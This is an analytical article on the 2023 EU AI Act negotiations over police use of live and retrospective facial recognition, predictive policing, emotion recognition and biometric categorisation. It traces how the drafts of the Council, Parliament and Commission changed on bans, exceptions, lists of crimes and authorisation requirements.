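# Police and biometric surveillance in the 2023 negotiations on the EU AI Act

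## How the Council and Parliament negotiated the policing rules

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the 27 national governments sit, pass EU laws. They reached a political agreement on the Act late on 8 December 2023. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets requirements for a longer list, and places few or no requirements on the rest.

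The dispute over policing was the last to be settled. Parliament wanted to stop police from using live facial recognition in public places, using software to predict who will offend, inferring emotions from faces and voices, and sorting people by traits such as religion or political opinion. Most governments wanted to keep these tools available and to exclude national security from the law entirely.

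Parliament and the Council must adopt an identical text. They usually work it out in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. The presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months, negotiates for all the governments. Spain held the presidency from July to December 2023 and could offer only what Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, had authorized. Before an important session, Spain would send the ambassadors a paper with possible compromises and ask how far each country could move. These papers are the best evidence of what governments would give up.

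Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, led the negotiations for the Council. Parliament's co-rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill and negotiate its text, were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, represented the Commission.

### Banned or high-risk

Most of the bargaining was about whether to ban a police use of AI or merely regulate it. Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices and any exceptions to them. Annex III lists high-risk systems, which police may buy and run if the provider and the user meet duties such as documentation, human oversight and registration.

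The difference between banning a police use and classing it as high-risk has grown since 2023. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk biometric and policing systems were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 the institutions agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, as Bracy reported in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The Council has since adopted the amending law, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A police use that moved from "banned" to "high-risk" in 2023 therefore does not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027.

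In a note for the ambassadors dated 17 October 2023, the presidency compared the starting positions for each use. The note is filed as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), document 13921/23.

| Use | Commission, April 2021 | Council, 6 December 2022 | Parliament, 14 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification in public places | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for police, with wider exceptions | Banned for everyone, no exceptions |
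| Post identification | High-risk | High-risk | Banned, except for police with a judge's authorisation |
| Individual predictive policing | High-risk | High-risk | Banned |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities | High-risk for police and border authorities | Banned for police, borders, workplaces and education |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Allowed, with transparency duties | Allowed, with transparency duties | Banned |
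| Mass scraping of faces for databases | No rule | No rule | Banned |
| National security | No exclusion | Outside the Act | No exclusion |

Parliament deliberately stood alone on most of these uses. Tudorache told reporters that members had gone further than the Commission "by taking away the exclusions for law enforcement" (Euronews, 2023). Several governments had already declared that they would not accept bans on biometric identification. In *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, called the gap between the institutions vast. EDRi wanted the bans, but the table supports its description.

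### The October package

The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, right after Parliament's vote and before Spain took over the Council presidency, and the institutions did little more than set out their priorities. On 18 July they agreed on some of the easier parts, including most of the chapter on support for innovation. On 2 and 3 October, in Strasbourg, Spain tried and failed to settle how the law would classify systems as high-risk and which uses would go on the list. For the next round, the negotiators held back the biometric and policing entries on that list to discuss them together with the bans.

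In the October note, Spain suggested a package in which Parliament would drop most of its new bans and, in exchange, the uses taken off the banned list would become high-risk. The Council might then add safeguards, such as monitoring at EU level. Only the ban on scraping looked easy to agree on, because national officials had already shown they were open to it. For the other bans, Spain sketched narrow versions. One option was to ban emotion recognition at work and in education but classify police use as high-risk. Live facial recognition would stay banned in principle, with fewer exceptions than the governments had asked for in 2022. Spain offered these ideas for discussion, without legal drafting, and asked the ambassadors only for early feedback.

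Much of Spain's offer on high-risk status repeated what the Council had already accepted. In December 2022 it had agreed to that status for searches of recorded footage, individual predictive policing and police emotion recognition, so the governments conceded nothing by offering it again. The new parts were high-risk status for biometric categorisation and for emotion recognition outside policing and border control. Spain also wanted to remove crime analytics (software that searches large data sets for hidden patterns) and checks on travel documents from the high-risk list. The safeguards on live facial recognition were a larger concession to Parliament, because they would require the governments to back down from their own text.

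At the fourth trilogue, in Brussels on 24 October, the negotiators agreed on the method for classifying high-risk systems. They also discussed bans and policing but did not reach agreement on either.

### Parliament's counter-offer and the ambassadors' reply

Ten days later, on 3 November, the offices of Parliament's negotiators, Tudorache and Benifei, circulated a text that gave up the total ban on live facial recognition and allowed it for narrow purposes. In return, the law would ban scraping, biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition at work and in education. Predictive policing remained unresolved. ID Tech's *Compromise AI Act Would Drop Biometric Ban* (2023) and Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* both reported the proposal, but these trade publications were summarising the Brussels news outlet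 Euractiv, so they amount to one source. ID Tech was wrong to write that Parliament had "secured" the longer list of bans, because three weeks later Spain was still asking the ambassadors whether they could accept a shorter one.

Parliament's negotiators did not publicly acknowledge this shift. In mid-November, Tudorache told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Parliament's position on facial recognition was unchanged, and Benifei said it could not "concede too much on law enforcement". The June mandate was still formally in place. But Digital Watch, in *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section*, reported a further counter-proposal from the two men that removed crime analytics from the high-risk list, as Spain had suggested in October.

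Disagreement over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, could also have blocked the law. On 10 November Parliament's team walked out of a meeting after France and Germany objected to the planned rules for these models. Tudorache described three linked disputes, over foundation models, police uses and the division of enforcement between EU and national authorities, and insisted on solving them in parallel. Linking the disputes allowed each side to trade concessions in one for gains in another, though it would leave little to trade when negotiators reached the last one.

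On 24 November Spain turned its package into legal text. The text appears in a second Council of the EU note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), document 15688/23. The note sets the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of each provision side by side, followed by a draft agreement and, for disputed points, Spain's own compromise. It marks provisions that were ready for confirmation in green and those that still needed a political decision in red. The bans, the police exceptions and national security were all marked red.

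In the note, Spain acknowledged the "very limited flexibilities of the Member States" on bans. It proposed accepting the bans on scraping and on emotion recognition at work and in education, along with narrow bans on biometric categorisation and individual predictive policing. It also asked the ambassadors for a light version of the fundamental rights impact assessment that Parliament wanted users of high-risk systems to carry out before using them. Spain called some form of this assessment "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal and explicitly linked it to the bans and the police exceptions. It warned that Parliament would not accept the Council's wording on national security, and offered new wording.

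The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023) gives almost no detail about the ambassadors' reply. It states that Coreper "started" preparing a revised mandate on 29 November, when policing was on the agenda, and "finished" on 1 December, after turning to AI models and governance. The countries' positions are known from leaked minutes, which Investigate Europe (2025) obtained and published in part. On 29 November, Denmark wanted to limit any ban to cases with a risk of discrimination. France and six other countries pressed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland opposed a complete ban on predictive policing. A news brief from the time, which the Portuguese consumer-law association apDC reposted as *AI Act’s COREPER mandates, CRA final agreement* (2023), similarly reports that the ambassadors made concessions on the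 impact assessment but were much less willing to make them on bans and national security.

### Why Spain was in a hurry

Spain's Council presidency ended on 31 December 2023. Belgium would take over, followed by Hungary under Viktor Orbán. European elections were due in June 2024, and members of Parliament would be campaigning by spring. Investigate Europe reported that Spain wanted to finish before the elections, in which the far right was expected to make gains, and before the Hungarian presidency. The timing makes this motive plausible.

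Spain also had a stake in the substance of the rules. According to Investigate Europe, Spain and the Netherlands were the only EU countries that admitted to using predictive policing algorithms. According to the leaked minutes, Spain's ambassador told Coreper in October that predictive policing was "an important tool" for effective law enforcement. The October note contains almost the same phrase, which is a good reason to trust the minutes.

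Parliament's negotiators had also limited their own options by setting a deadline. In November, Tudorache had said, "We look at the sixth of December as the last date." Delay was probably a greater risk for Parliament than for the governments, because without a law there would be no new bans.

### The last session

The fifth trilogue began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours, until 1pm the next day, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. It produced a provisional deal on AI models. At one point the Council announced on its website a full agreement that had not been reached, and staff quickly removed the entry. An anonymous official who was in the room told Investigate Europe, in an account published more than a year later, that the negotiators reached the bans only at 6am on Thursday. This relies on one person's memory, but it fits the timetable and would leave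 about seven hours for the bans before Breton announced a break until Friday morning. "We need to sleep so we can reassess the texts," another unnamed participant told Reuters, as relayed in IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023).

During the recess, Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position, including an exception allowing biometric profiling by race, politics or religion where there was a link to a specific threat. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now called the proposed document "an absolute disgrace".

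After the deal, the German news site netzpolitik.org published a text from the trilogue with an article by Henning, *The Member States' Wish List*. This December paper contains the same exception that Baccini described on the Thursday, so the negotiators probably had it, or a similar version, during the first sitting. Its heading, "Prohibitions – final deal", is misleading because the negotiators later changed parts of it. Some passages are labelled as the Commission's and others as already agreed in draft, so not all of it is the Council's own work. It is still solid evidence of what the Council put to Parliament that week. On recorded footage, for example, the proposal was still "High-risk use case only", as in the October trade, with an added duty to notify the authorities.

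Henning relays a Euractiv report that Tudorache supported the Council's demands, at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrat group, whose party governed Spain. Benifei, from the same group, reportedly opposed them. No published document confirms this split in Parliament's team. If it happened, it was probably over how much to concede, since Benifei had said on the Wednesday that Parliament should make "some openings" to the Council's exceptions if someone independent supervised the police. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

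Talks resumed at 9am on Friday 8 December. Negotiators had already dealt with AI models and spent the day on bans and national security. The two sides examined proposals in separate rooms, Agence Europe reported in *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*, and Parliament was still asking for a ban on remote biometric identification when that bulletin went to press. The two sides reached a deal shortly before midnight, after about 37 hours of negotiation.

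Agence Europe judged that the Council had the advantage that Friday. The result on live facial recognition and police emotion recognition follows Spain's October outline. But Henning, relying on the first reports of the deal, found that Parliament had prevailed on biometric categorisation and had obtained limits on searches of recorded footage that were not in the December paper.

Officials spent the following weeks turning the political agreement into legal text. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), the German liberal Svenja Hahn, one of Parliament's shadow rapporteurs (members who follow a bill for their political group), was still attacking the facial-recognition rules in January. The ambassadors endorsed the agreement on 2 February 2024, with few last-minute changes, a source told Agence Europe.

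## Facial recognition in public places, live and on recorded footage

The negotiations over live facial recognition concerned only remote biometric identification, which the Act defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Faces are the usual data, but the recitals (the explanatory preamble) in the Council of the European Union's text of the final Act also mention gait, voice and heart rate.

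The definition of biometric identification excludes verification, such as unlocking a phone with a face. The phone compares the face with one stored record to confirm that the person is its owner. The recitals also exempt police from needing authorisation under the Act when they look up someone who refuses to give a name during an identity check. The governments had asked for this in 2022, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*.

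Software that counts a crowd or flags an abandoned suitcase is also outside the definition, because it does not compare anyone with a database. France allowed such software at the 2024 Paris Olympics, under a law that forbade facial recognition. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, suggest that such methods could now spread across the EU. They could, but the Act's rules on live identification never restricted them. Those rules would apply only if the police then compared the suitcase owner's face with a watchlist.

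The live rules cover "publicly accessible" places, meaning any physical space open to an undetermined number of people. These include shops, stadiums and stations, even if visitors need a ticket, but not offices or websites. At Coreper in late November 2023, Greece's ambassador "demanded an explicit exclusion" for prisons and border zones, according to minutes obtained by Maggiore and colleagues. Greece largely got this exclusion, but in a recital rather than an article. Under the Act, an airport is a public place except for its border control area.

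### The case for a total ban

Campaigners pressed the governments to accept Parliament's ban on live identification and extend it. In a letter of 29 November, Amnesty International (2023) called for a full ban on remote biometric identification and warned that police use of AI worsens a "profound power imbalance" between the state and the people it polices.

The argument for allowing no exceptions starts from the fact that a live system has to measure every passing face and compare it with the watchlist, so a search for one person is a search of everyone in the square. Because kidnappings and terrorist attacks come without warning, a police force that wants to use an exception needs the cameras, software and database in place beforehand. An exception for rare emergencies therefore puts permanent equipment in ordinary places. Passers-by cannot tell whether the matching is switched on or who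 is on the list, and some will stay away from a demonstration or a mosque, although going there is lawful. If this is right, requiring a judge to approve each search does not remove the harm, because people are reacting to the possibility of a search.

Nobody disputes that the system has to scan everyone, and the legislators also accepted the point about deterrence. They wrote in recital 32 that live identification may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling, though they didn't estimate how many. They also warned there of errors that fall unevenly by ethnicity, age and sex. Those errors are a reason to ban today's systems but a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because accuracy can improve, though a more accurate system would probably deter more people. The claim about permanent equipment is easier to dispute. Police can bring cameras in a van for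 one afternoon, and many cities already have cameras, so the important question is how easily a force can switch on the matching.

Governments replied that going without these searches would also do harm. If police have a photograph of an abducted child, a network of cameras might find her in minutes. It might also find a known terrorist on the way to a target, or a murderer on the run, just as quickly. Governments thought such searches were worth the intrusion if they were limited in time and place and a judge enforced the limits. This argument is persuasive for individual cases, but it does not address the worry that the list of permitted cases will grow. The negotiations gave some support to that worry, as the Council's list of crimes grew by almost half in two weeks.

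On 14 June 2023 the European People's Party, the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, asked the plenary to add exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. The plenary rejected them. Six months later Parliament's negotiators accepted similar exceptions from the Council in exchange for other bans.

### Three exceptions, seven texts

The tables use the Council of the EU's October note, the Council of the EU's November note and the December paper from Henning.

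| Text | Victims | Threats | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Specific potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack | Perpetrators or suspects of listed crimes |
| Council, December 2022 | Same | Adds health and critical infrastructure, drops "imminent" | Anyone sought in a case about a listed crime or another specified serious offence |
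| Parliament, June 2023 | No exception | No exception | No exception |
| October note | Victims of abduction, trafficking, or sexual exploitation of women and children | Commission wording, with infrastructure only for serious disturbances | A shorter list of crimes |
| November note | As in October | Imminent threat to life, or a specific and imminent threat of an attack by terrorists or on critical infrastructure | A still shorter list |
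| December paper | As in October | Imminent threat to life, or a "specific, genuine and foreseeable" terrorist threat | A longer list |
| Final Act | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and any missing person | Imminent threat to life, or a terrorist threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable | Suspects only, for listed crimes |

The exception for victims became narrower in October, then wider at the end of the negotiations. Police may now use live facial recognition to find any missing person, including an adult with dementia, without any sign of a crime. The terrorism exception also loosened after November, when it required a "specific and imminent" threat. A "genuine and foreseeable" threat is now enough. A large public event could meet that test for weeks at a time, so the scope of the exception depends heavily on how strictly judges read "strictly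 necessary". The last change to the exception for suspects favoured Parliament. The November and December wording covered "a natural person" sought for an investigation, which could include a witness, but the final wording covers only suspects.

Negotiators also argued over which crimes would qualify and who would have to approve a search.

| Text | Crimes listed | Arson listed | Maximum sentence must be at least | Who authorises | Deadline for urgent requests |
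|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 32 | Yes | 3 years | Judicial or independent administrative authority | None; during or after use |
| Council, 2022 | 32, plus other specified offences | Yes | 3 years, or 5 if unlisted | Same | "Without undue delay" |
| Parliament | No use | No use | No use | No use | No use |
| October note | 16 | Yes | Not discussed | Judicial authority only, as an option | Not discussed |
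| November note | 13 | No | 4 years | Judicial or independent administrative authority | 48 hours |
| December paper | 19 | Yes | 4 years | Judicial authority only | 48 hours |
| Final Act | 16 | No | 4 years | Judicial or independent administrative authority | 24 hours |

The Commission took its 32 crimes from the law on the European Arrest Warrant. The sentence in the table is the maximum that national law allows for the crime, not what the suspect is likely to receive. A crime must be on the list and meet the sentence threshold, so a listed crime with a three-year maximum in one country does not qualify there.

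Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary joined France in asking Coreper for a longer list. Maggiore and colleagues write that several states wanted dozens more crimes. Restoring the Commission's list would have added 19 to Spain's 13. The seven countries got part of what they wanted in the December paper, which added arson, sabotage, organised or armed robbery, computer crime, environmental crime and trafficking in cultural goods. Parliament's negotiators then got three of the six removed. The final list, shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex II*, has 16 crimes, as the October list did, but it leaves out arson and racism and xenophobia and includes hijacking and environmental crime instead.

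### Searching for an arsonist

Suppose police want to use live facial recognition at a railway station to catch a man they suspect of burning down an empty warehouse. Arson carries ten years in prison in their country, and national law allows everything that EU law permits. The Commission's and Council's texts would have let the police ask for authorisation, but Parliament's would not. Spain's October list of offences included arson, its November list left it out, and the December paper put it back. The final list, in Annex II, does not include arson, so the search would be illegal.

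This limit is odd, because the same police could search live for someone suspected of an environmental crime with a four-year maximum sentence. They could also search for the arsonist if the facts were slightly different. If the fire had killed someone, he might be a murder suspect. If he had set fire to a signal box, the crime might count as sabotage, since the Act leaves the definition of each crime to national law. If the police had good evidence that he was about to burn down an occupied building, they could rely on the exception for imminent threats to life, which does not depend on the list of crimes.

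### What police have to do before and after a live search

Police may use live facial recognition to search for an armed robbery suspect, because armed robbery is one of the 16 crimes listed in the Act, but only in a country whose own law permits live identification. Each country decides whether to permit it, for which of the Act's three purposes and for which of the listed crimes. It may set stricter rules than the Act's, and must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU justice policy, so these rules largely do not bind their police.

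The police force must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In an emergency it may register later, but it cannot postpone the assessment. The November and December drafts would have let it postpone both.

It then sends a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority. That body may approve the search only if objective evidence or "clear indications" show that it is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the time, area and people covered to the strict minimum. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person.

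If there is no time to ask first, police can start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. A recital exempts from deletion any material they acquired lawfully under other rules, so they could presumably keep the station's ordinary CCTV recording. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone.

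Police must report each use to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures.

In October Spain initially suggested reports on the size of the watchlist, the number of people affected and the error rate, but the final Act guarantees only figures on the number of requests the authorities decided and the outcomes. The December paper would also have given the Commission "systemic oversight and control", with the power to open inquiries on its own initiative, but the final article omits that clause. According to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, also found that systems being tested in regulatory sandboxes (supervised trial schemes) need neither the rights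 assessment nor registration, and he feared that police could use them in an emergency.

Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* makes the broader complaint that EU law, for the first time, sets conditions for using these systems when it could have banned them. EDRi acknowledged that the conditions were narrower than governments had wanted, but still thought they gave governments a way to use the systems. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, thinks such fears go too far, because an exception in the Act does not override national constitutions. Ekker is right about the law, but a government that wants live identification can now use the Act as a model for its own statute and tell its parliament that the EU has approved it.

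### Recorded footage

In "post" identification, police compare faces in recorded footage after a "significant delay". This is a more ordinary tool than live identification. For example, a detective with a picture of an unknown thief can search the police's photographs for a match to try to identify the thief.

Even with a judge's prior approval, Parliament would have allowed facial recognition searches of recorded footage only for a specific serious crime that had already happened. It defined "serious" by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lists crimes with a cross-border dimension. In October, Spain pointed out that the list includes corruption but not murder, so Parliament's text, read literally, would have barred these searches in murder cases. The Council still offered only to classify the searches as high-risk, with a duty to notify.

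The final rule is in Article 26(10), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces. Police who search footage for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval from a judicial authority or an administrative one whose decisions a court can review. Unlike for live searches, the administrative authority does not have to be independent. Police may ask for approval beforehand or up to 48 hours later, even if the case is not urgent. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. The rule forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of crime or a missing person, and it requires police to record every use in the case file.

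A large exception lets police make the "initial identification of a potential suspect" without approval if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. In the warehouse case, the Act forbids a live search for the arsonist, but police could take a still of an unknown man carrying a petrol can from recorded footage and run it through their database. Once they had his name, they would need approval to trace him through recordings from the city's other cameras.

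### Did the drafters change the deal?

Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reports that Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur, objected to the drafting in January 2024. She said the text drafted by 22 December let police search recorded footage without court approval, which the December deal had not allowed. According to a Council of the European Union note, however, the work in January brought the recitals into line with articles that the negotiators had already agreed at the final trilogue.

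The negotiators announced the deal without publishing a legal text, so the best evidence of what they agreed is how people described it at the time. Henning wrote that police could search recorded footage for people convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", and Parliament's press release of 9 December used the same words. Article 26(10) refers only to "a criminal offence", so the word "serious" was dropped, along with any minimum level of crime. Police can now search recorded footage for a shoplifting suspect if the search is strictly necessary for the investigation.

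The evidence on court approval is less clear. Parliament had asked for it, but the early descriptions do not show whether it was meant to cover every search. The exception for first identifications had already appeared in October, when Spain proposed that police should need no authorisation for "the first identification of crime perpetrators" but should need it to search for a known person across several public places. The final rule is very close to that proposal. Someone probably went back to the October compromise when turning a vague political agreement into law, and Hahn had reason to be angry about the result.

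### How much delay is "significant"?

The rules for live and recorded images differ so much that police have a reason to describe a search as post identification. The legislators anticipated this and wrote in recital 17 that "minor delays" do not take a system outside the live rules, but they did not specify how many minutes or hours count as minor.

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. They are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines leave what counts as live identification to the facts of each case. The Commission adds that one device may search both live and recorded footage, so the equipment's label doesn't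 show which kind of search police are running. A sensible test would be whether police get the match in time to stop the person on the spot.

Some legislatures have already used their freedom to permit live searches. The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and police in Frankfurt began live identification around the main railway station in July 2025.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that breach the country's child-protection law, a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attend. Attending is a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police send an image to a state forensic institute, which searches official photographs for a match.

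If police get a match while the march is still going on, the search looks like real-time identification and fits none of the exceptions. Attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence and does not carry four years in prison. Article 5 would forbid the search, provided that policing a petty offence counts as law enforcement. If police photograph the crowd and look for names the following week, the search is post identification, and Article 26(10) governs it. Hungary would still have trouble justifying the search, because that article requires a link to a criminal offence or another listed ground, and a petty offence may not be enough. But the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 26(10), to December 2027. Until then, the main legal constraint on matching faces a week later is data protection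 law.

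## Predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Parliament wanted to ban three practices besides facial recognition, which police use to identify people. With predictive policing, police try to determine whether a person will commit a crime; with emotion recognition, what the person feels or intends; and with biometric categorisation, which religious or political group the person belongs to. Parliament was most successful on biometric categorisation and least successful on emotion recognition, which police and border guards may still use.

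### Predicting who will offend

Individual predictive policing uses AI to estimate how likely a particular person is to commit a crime. The software looks for patterns in old police files and in social and economic data, then gives each person a risk score. Police can use the scores to decide whom to check or watch. Courts and prisons use similar tools when deciding on detention and release.

Parliament's ban, which the Council of the EU's November note reproduces, covered the sale and use of AI to assess whether people or groups would offend or reoffend. It applied to administrative offences as well as crimes, and to predictions based on a person's profile, personality, location or past criminal behaviour. For example, it would have prevented a prison service from using AI to predict reoffending from an inmate's convictions.

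In the Council of the EU's October note, Spain's first alternative was to add a clause to the existing ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly because of it). The clause would have stopped police from restricting someone's rights "based solely on the AI output", without reasonable suspicion.

In November Spain drafted a separate ban on predicting crimes, but worded it badly. The draft prohibited predicting a crime "based solely on the output of that system, infringing fundamental or civil rights". A system's prediction is always its output, so it is hard to see what "solely" excluded, and infringing fundamental rights was already illegal. Spain noted beside the draft that most predictive policing would remain classified as high-risk.

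Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, the German version of the netzpolitik.org article, reproduces the clearer wording of the December paper. That wording would have banned placing someone under criminal investigation solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion "and without a meaningful human assessment". Police could still have used a score to choose whom to stop in the street or visit at home. Read literally, the "and" also meant that a meaningful assessment by an officer would have made an investigation lawful, even if the officer had no other grounds for suspicion.

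Spain was already using predictive policing when its ambassador defended it at Coreper. Maggiore and colleagues name only the Netherlands as another EU country that admits to using it, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also mention Precobs, a crime-forecasting system in Germany and Switzerland. The best-known Spanish system is VioGén, which the interior ministry introduced in 2007. After a woman reports domestic violence, officers fill in a questionnaire and the software estimates the risk that the man will attack her again. Parliament's ban on predicting reoffending could have covered VioGén, if the system counts as AI, but Spain's drafts would not have.

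Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland supported Spain, but the governments' initial positions differed. In January 2023 Germany was leaning towards the position of Parliament's negotiators on predictive policing, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*, which relays a Euractiv analysis.

The final clause, Article 5(1)(d), bans AI that assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Parliament regained the ban on selling such systems, which the November and December drafts had left out, but lost its references to location,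 past criminal behaviour, administrative offences and groups. The omission of groups matters less, because the guidelines treat applying a group profile to an individual as profiling that person.

The final Act kept the word "solely" from October but used it differently. In the Council's drafts it applied to the police decision, so the test was whether anyone had looked beyond the score, whereas in the final Act it applies to what the score is based on. EU law defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's behaviour, reliability or movements, so nearly every risk score is profiling, and without "solely" the ban would cover almost all of them. Because the word is there, a police force might hope to avoid the ban by adding one more variable. To try to prevent this, the guidelines require any additional element to be "real, substantial and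 meaningful".

It is unclear whether a criminal record is enough. A conviction is a verifiable fact, but a ten-year-old conviction for theft has no direct link to a possible future burglary. The guidelines accept a tool that helps a judge decide on pre-trial detention by using the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with age group, income and employment status. But the person in such a case is already accused of a serious crime, and a court may well take a different view of software that scores everyone in a city who has an old conviction.

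The October and December drafts would probably have allowed a police force to score residents by age, address, debts and type of car, as long as an officer reviewed each high score before visiting the person. The final Act forbids this because the officer has no facts linking the resident to a crime. Maggiore and colleagues write that the final text permits predictive policing "as long as there is human oversight", which describes the December draft better than the law. However, if police already have messages in which two suspects try to buy guns, the Act allows them to use AI to combine number-plate records with crime locations and help assess the risk of a robbery.

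A map of likely burglary sites is lawful under Article 5(1)(d) because it does not assess individuals. The corresponding high-risk entry also concerns the risk posed by a natural person, so its duties probably do not apply to a pure map either. Police would lose this freedom if the software added the neighbourhood's score to a resident's profile and then rated the resident. Even Parliament's text may not have banned the map, because it referred to "the person's location" and not to crime in an area.

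Because administrative offences were dropped from the ban, whether Article 5(1)(d) applies can depend on how an offence is classified. Under the guidelines, a tax office would normally break the ban if it predicted criminal tax fraud from dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. If it were looking for administrative irregularities, Article 5(1)(d) would not apply, though the ban on social scoring still might. A government cannot avoid the ban simply by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, because EU courts decide for themselves what counts as a criminal offence.

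Campaigners' main objection was discrimination. *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a letter hosted by the European Network Against Racism, told governments that police AI disproportionately targets marginalised communities. This can happen when police record more crime where they patrol more, the software learns to rate the people there as risky, and police then watch them more closely and record still more crime. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that historical data can reinforce bias. Another objection would hold even if the software were accurate: people should answer for what they have done, as recital 42 says, and not for what others like them did.

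The case for predictive policing is that police have too few officers and already decide whom to watch, often on instinct. A score applies the same criteria to everyone, and outsiders can test it for errors. This is a good argument at a parole hearing, where someone has to make a prediction anyway, but a much weaker one for picking suspects out of the general population. Article 5(1)(d) roughly follows that distinction. The ban does not cover maps that predict where crime will occur, although biased records distort these as well as personal scores.

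### Reading emotions

The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data to identify or infer emotions or intentions. Under the guidelines, software that detects a smile falls outside this definition unless it also infers that the person is happy. Inferring anger from the way someone types counts as emotion recognition, but inferring it from the words of an email does not. The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so it does not cover systems that warn drowsy drivers.

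Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education, without exceptions. In October Spain offered the ambassadors two options. The first would have banned only specific uses in all four areas, excluding crowd screening and medical, safety and "possibly beneficial" uses. The second would have banned certain uses at work and in education and kept police and border use classified as high-risk. Spain chose the second for its November draft but extended the ban to all uses in those two areas except for medical or safety reasons. The draft also banned selling the systems. The December paper kept the same areas and exceptions but banned only use. Article 5(1)(f) bans both sale and use.

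At the ambassadors' meeting on 29 November, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a position similar to Denmark's, that a ban should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. They were "generally critical" of extending bans to law enforcement, according to Maggiore and colleagues. Spain's draft already exempted the police, so these governments were presumably trying to stop Spain from conceding more to Parliament.

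In Recital 44, the legislators expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always show them in the same way. Software trained on one population may misread both a frightened traveller who looks calm and a truthful one who looks nervous because of a missed connection.

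These doubts apply to police as much as to employers. The recital justifies the narrower ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education. But an asylum seeker has less power in dealing with a border officer than a job applicant has with an employer, and cannot simply apply elsewhere. The governments' resistance explains the limits of the ban better than the recital does.

A border agency may interview travellers with a lie detector that analyses their faces and voices, which the Act treats as a high-risk system. If the agency used the same system to interview applicants for jobs as border guards, it would break Article 5(1)(f), because the guidelines extend "workplace" to recruitment. Maggiore and colleagues had called this point unclear in January 2025, two weeks before the guidelines appeared. The agency could not claim a safety exception on the ground that dishonest guards might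 steal, since the guidelines limit safety to protecting life and health. Under the guidelines, the ban also covers intentions, which would count against an argument that a lie is not an emotion.

Customers get less protection than staff. A call centre may analyse its callers' voices for anger but not its employees' voices, and a supermarket may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery. Maggiore and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that the Act would stop companies from tracking shoppers to analyse their buying intentions. Other rules, including data protection law, may still stop them.

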